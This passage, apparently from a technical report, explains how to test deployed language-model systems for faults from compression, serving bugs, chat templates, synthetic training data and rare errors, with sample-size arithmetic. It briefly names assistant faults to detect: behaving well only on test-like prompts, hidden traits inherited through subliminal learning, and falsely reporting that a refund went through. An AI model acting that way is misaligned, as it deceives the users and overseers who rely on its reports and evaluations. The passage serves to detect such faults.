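For ordinary skills, total accuracy can hide the effects of compression. If 20 of 500 answers change from right to wrong and 20 others change from wrong to right, the score stays the same despite these 40 flips. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) found such flips at every level of compression it tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) discusses work that counts them, but notes that harmless changes in the order of calculations can alter some answers. The company should first count the flips between two uncompressed serving setups, then check whether compression causes more.

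Wrong sampling settings can also cause faults. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes large differences between the company's own service and other hosts running its open Kimi models, and traces a significant share of the problem cases to these settings. Tool calls can also depend on the chat template. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* advises people who serve Kimi K2 with vLLM to use a version with corrected templates.

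Changing a model's settings can also invalidate a calibrated error rate. Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers that should include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) calibrated this method under one group of settings and applied it under another, keeping the level of compression the same. On a set of hard academic questions, the answer sets included the right answer 90.1% of the time when the settings matched. When the settings differed, they included it 84.2% of the time on average and 71.9% in the worst case.

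Some serving faults affect only a few requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One sent requests to servers set up for much longer texts, affecting 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's evaluations didn't capture the damage, in part because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. User complaints led Anthropic to investigate, and it decided to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

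### A guardrail tested on 5,000 real messages

Synthetic data can also make a model's training data more like the text it handles in real use. Cheng, Gentile and colleagues (2025), in *Backprompting*, trained a guardrail, a small classifier that detects health advice in a chatbot's answers. Existing training sets consist of text from medical research and online health communities, but the guardrail has to classify text from a language model. The team therefore used a language model to generate the question that each passage in those sets probably answered, and then a new answer to that question. People labeled one example from each cluster of similar answers, and software gave the rest of the cluster the same label.

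They tested the classifiers on a benchmark of 402 texts, 60% of which contained health advice, and on 5,000 production messages, only eight of which did. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's accuracy and false-alarm rates.

| Training data | Benchmark accuracy | Production accuracy | False alarms | Advice missed, of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 81.3% | 96.1% | about 194 | about 1 |
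| Synthetic | 82.1% | 97.5% | 123 | 0 |
| Mixed, one stage | 75.6% | 99.2% | 35 | 3 |
| Mixed, then synthetic | 85.3% | 97.1% | 143 | 0 |
| None, always answers "no" | 40.0% | 99.8% | 0 | 8 |

The detector trained on synthetic data did better in production than the one trained on academic data, mainly because it raised about 70 fewer false alarms. That difference was measured on nearly 5,000 messages without advice, though all of them come from one period. There is very little evidence about how well the detector finds actual health advice, because the data included only eight examples. A detector that misses 31% of health advice would still find all eight about 5% of the time.

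Always answering "no" would have scored 99.8%, higher than every trained classifier, so production accuracy alone is a poor measure of performance here. Cheng and colleagues call the one-stage classifier their best in production, although it was the worst of the fine-tuned classifiers on the benchmark. By the arithmetic above, it missed three of the eight examples the guardrail should have caught. It may still be the right choice if false alarms are a serious problem and missed advice is harmless, but a company has to decide whether that is the case before it looks at the scores.

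The benchmark has 241 examples of advice, which is enough to compare how often the classifiers miss it. The production sample shows how many false alarms people would have to deal with.

### How many test items are enough

If a fault occurs at rate $p$, the chance that a test of $n$ independent items includes it at least once is $1-(1-p)^n$. The same formula applies to rare cases in a training set.

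Suppose the broadband assistant gives a wrong refund date in 1 of 2,000 turns. A benchmark of 500 representative items has a 22% chance of revealing the error, and a replay of 10,000 turns has a 99.3% chance.

| Fault rate | 500 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 99.3% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 2.5% | 39% |

Detecting a large fault takes far fewer test items. Maiorano (2026), in *LLM Readiness Harness*, removed the main safety rules from the prompt of a system that routes support tickets. On 60 tickets from each of two collections, the share of answers that obeyed company policy fell by 97 and 93 percentage points, and the automatic check blocked the release.

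If a test finds no faults at all, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the fault rate. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies $(1-p)^n=0.05$, which gives

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

With 500 clean items, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 167. With 10,000, the limit is 1 in 3,333. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 2,000 would take about 6,000 clean items. Turns from the same conversation often fail together, so 10,000 turns from 1,000 conversations give less assurance than 10,000 separate conversations.

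These formulas assume that the test items resemble real use and that the grader notices every fault. It helps to split the rate into three parts:

$$p=s\times f\times g,$$

where $s$ is the share of items that contain the trigger, $f$ is the chance that the assistant then fails, and $g$ is the chance that the grader notices. Say the wrong date appears only when the account lookup times out. This happens in 1 of 200 turns, and the assistant then makes up a date in 1 case out of 10, for a total of 1 in 2,000. If the grader notices only half of these, the chance that 10,000 replayed turns will reveal the fault drops from 99.3% to 92%.

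If the replay uses a simulated lookup that never times out, $s$ is zero, and no number of items will reveal the fault. The idle-session bug in Claude Code was probably this kind of case, since automated tests rarely wait an hour between messages. But once the company knows the trigger, it can include that trigger in every item. Running 30 messages with a timed-out lookup would then reveal the fault 96% of the time.

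Finding a fault also takes fewer items than measuring how often it occurs. A fault that occurs in 1 in 2,000 turns would appear about five times in a replay of 10,000 turns. If it appeared ten times with the next version, the company couldn't be confident that the assistant had become worse, because chance often produces a difference that large.

### Finding the cause

When the assembled system fails, the company can replace the model, the training data and the serving setup one at a time and see which change removes the fault. It should first save the exact text that reached the model in each failed turn, including the markers. It can then run each saved turn several times, because one good answer is weak evidence. In Kraishan's experiment, two runs of the same task without any inserted fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

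Changing the serving setup takes the least compute because it needs no training. The company keeps the weights the same and sends the saved turns to a reference setup that uses full precision and the training template. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* does this for Kimi K2 by sending a fixed set of prompts to another host and comparing that host's tool calls with those from Moonshot AI's own service. The company can also remove lines from the system prompt one at a time, as Anthropic did, or replace the retrieved articles with correct ones.

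To test the data, the company would train the control described earlier, a copy of the base model fine-tuned on human agents' answers. If the control fails as often as the deployed assistant, the generated dialogues probably aren't the cause. To test the base model, the company would fine-tune a different base model on the same generated dialogues. If a trait disappears with the new base model, it may have come through subliminal learning, provided the generator was built on the original base model.

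*Mobile AI Factory* (2026) shows why the choice of control matters. For spam detection, a small model scored 0.637 after training on 100 real examples and 0.935 after the researchers added 362 generated ones. A model trained on 4,045 mostly real examples scored 0.944. The generated data helped, but the comparison changes both the amount of data and its source. A control that added 362 real examples would show whether generated ones are as good.

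Changing one part at a time can mislead if a fault needs two causes. Suppose the assistant sometimes says that a refund has gone through when the payment tool has failed. The company tests two models in two serving setups and counts this error in 1,000 turns for each combination. The numbers are invented:

| Training data | Reference setup | Production setup |
|---|---|---|
| Generated dialogues | 40 | 160 |
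| Human agents' answers | 30 | 45 |

An engineer who changes only the serving setup of the deployed assistant will see errors fall from 160 to 40 and blame the software. Another who changes only the training data will see them fall from 160 to 45 and blame the generated dialogues. The full table shows that the generated data add 10 errors in the reference setup and the production setup adds 15 for the control. The remaining increase comes from the combination:

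$$(160-40)-(45-30)=105.$$

Fixing either part would remove most of the errors, so the company can choose the cheaper repair. Masud and Shefa measured a real case in which 4-bit compression sharply changed the students' preference, which had been stable at 16 and 8 bits. Compression hardly affected the controls, so a team that tested it only on a model trained with ordinary data would have concluded that compression was harmless.

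### Which test finds which fault

The next table compares benchmarks run on the model alone with end-to-end tests. "Measured" means a study described here or earlier observed the result, sometimes in only one system. "Inferred" means the result follows from how the test works or from the arithmetic above.

| Fault | Benchmark on the model alone | End-to-end test |
|---|---|---|
| Less varied answers | Finds it by sampling each prompt many times (measured) | Misses it with one answer per turn (inferred) |
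| Stock phrases and verbal tics | Misses them when grading answers singly (measured) | Finds them by counting words in real use (measured) |
| Hidden traits | Finds simple ones by comparison with a control (measured) | Finds them only if conversations bring them out (inferred) |
| Good behavior only on test-like prompts | Misses it if training resembled the test (measured) | Finds it if the sample contains other risky situations (inferred) |
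| Mismatched chat format | Finds it in some tasks, misses it in factual questions (measured) | Finds it if the test uses the production template (inferred) |
| Harmful line in the system prompt | Misses it if the test leaves the prompt out (inferred) | Missed it at first, found it with broader tasks (measured) |
| Poor search results for short questions | Misses them with generated questions (measured) | Finds them with real users' questions (measured) |
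| Misuse of retrieved articles | Finds it if items include bad articles (inferred) | Finds it if the grader can check the facts (inferred) |
| Explicit tool errors | Misses the weakness when tools always work (measured) | Finds it when tools fail during the test (measured) |
| Plausible but wrong tool results | Misses the weakness when tools always work (inferred) | Finds it only if the grader has the correct value (inferred) |
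| Trouble in long conversations | Misses it with single questions, finds it with many turns (measured) | Can miss it when replaying one turn (inferred) |
| Effects of compression | Misses them at 16 bits, finds them at 4 (measured) | Finds them if the test uses the deployed weights (inferred) |
| Intermittent serving bugs | Missed them (measured) | Missed one before release, and users reported it (measured) |
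| Faults that nobody has listed | Misses them (inferred) | Found one in an audited replay (measured) |
| Known but very rare dangers | Finds them with targeted items (inferred) | Misses them if the sample has no such case (inferred) |
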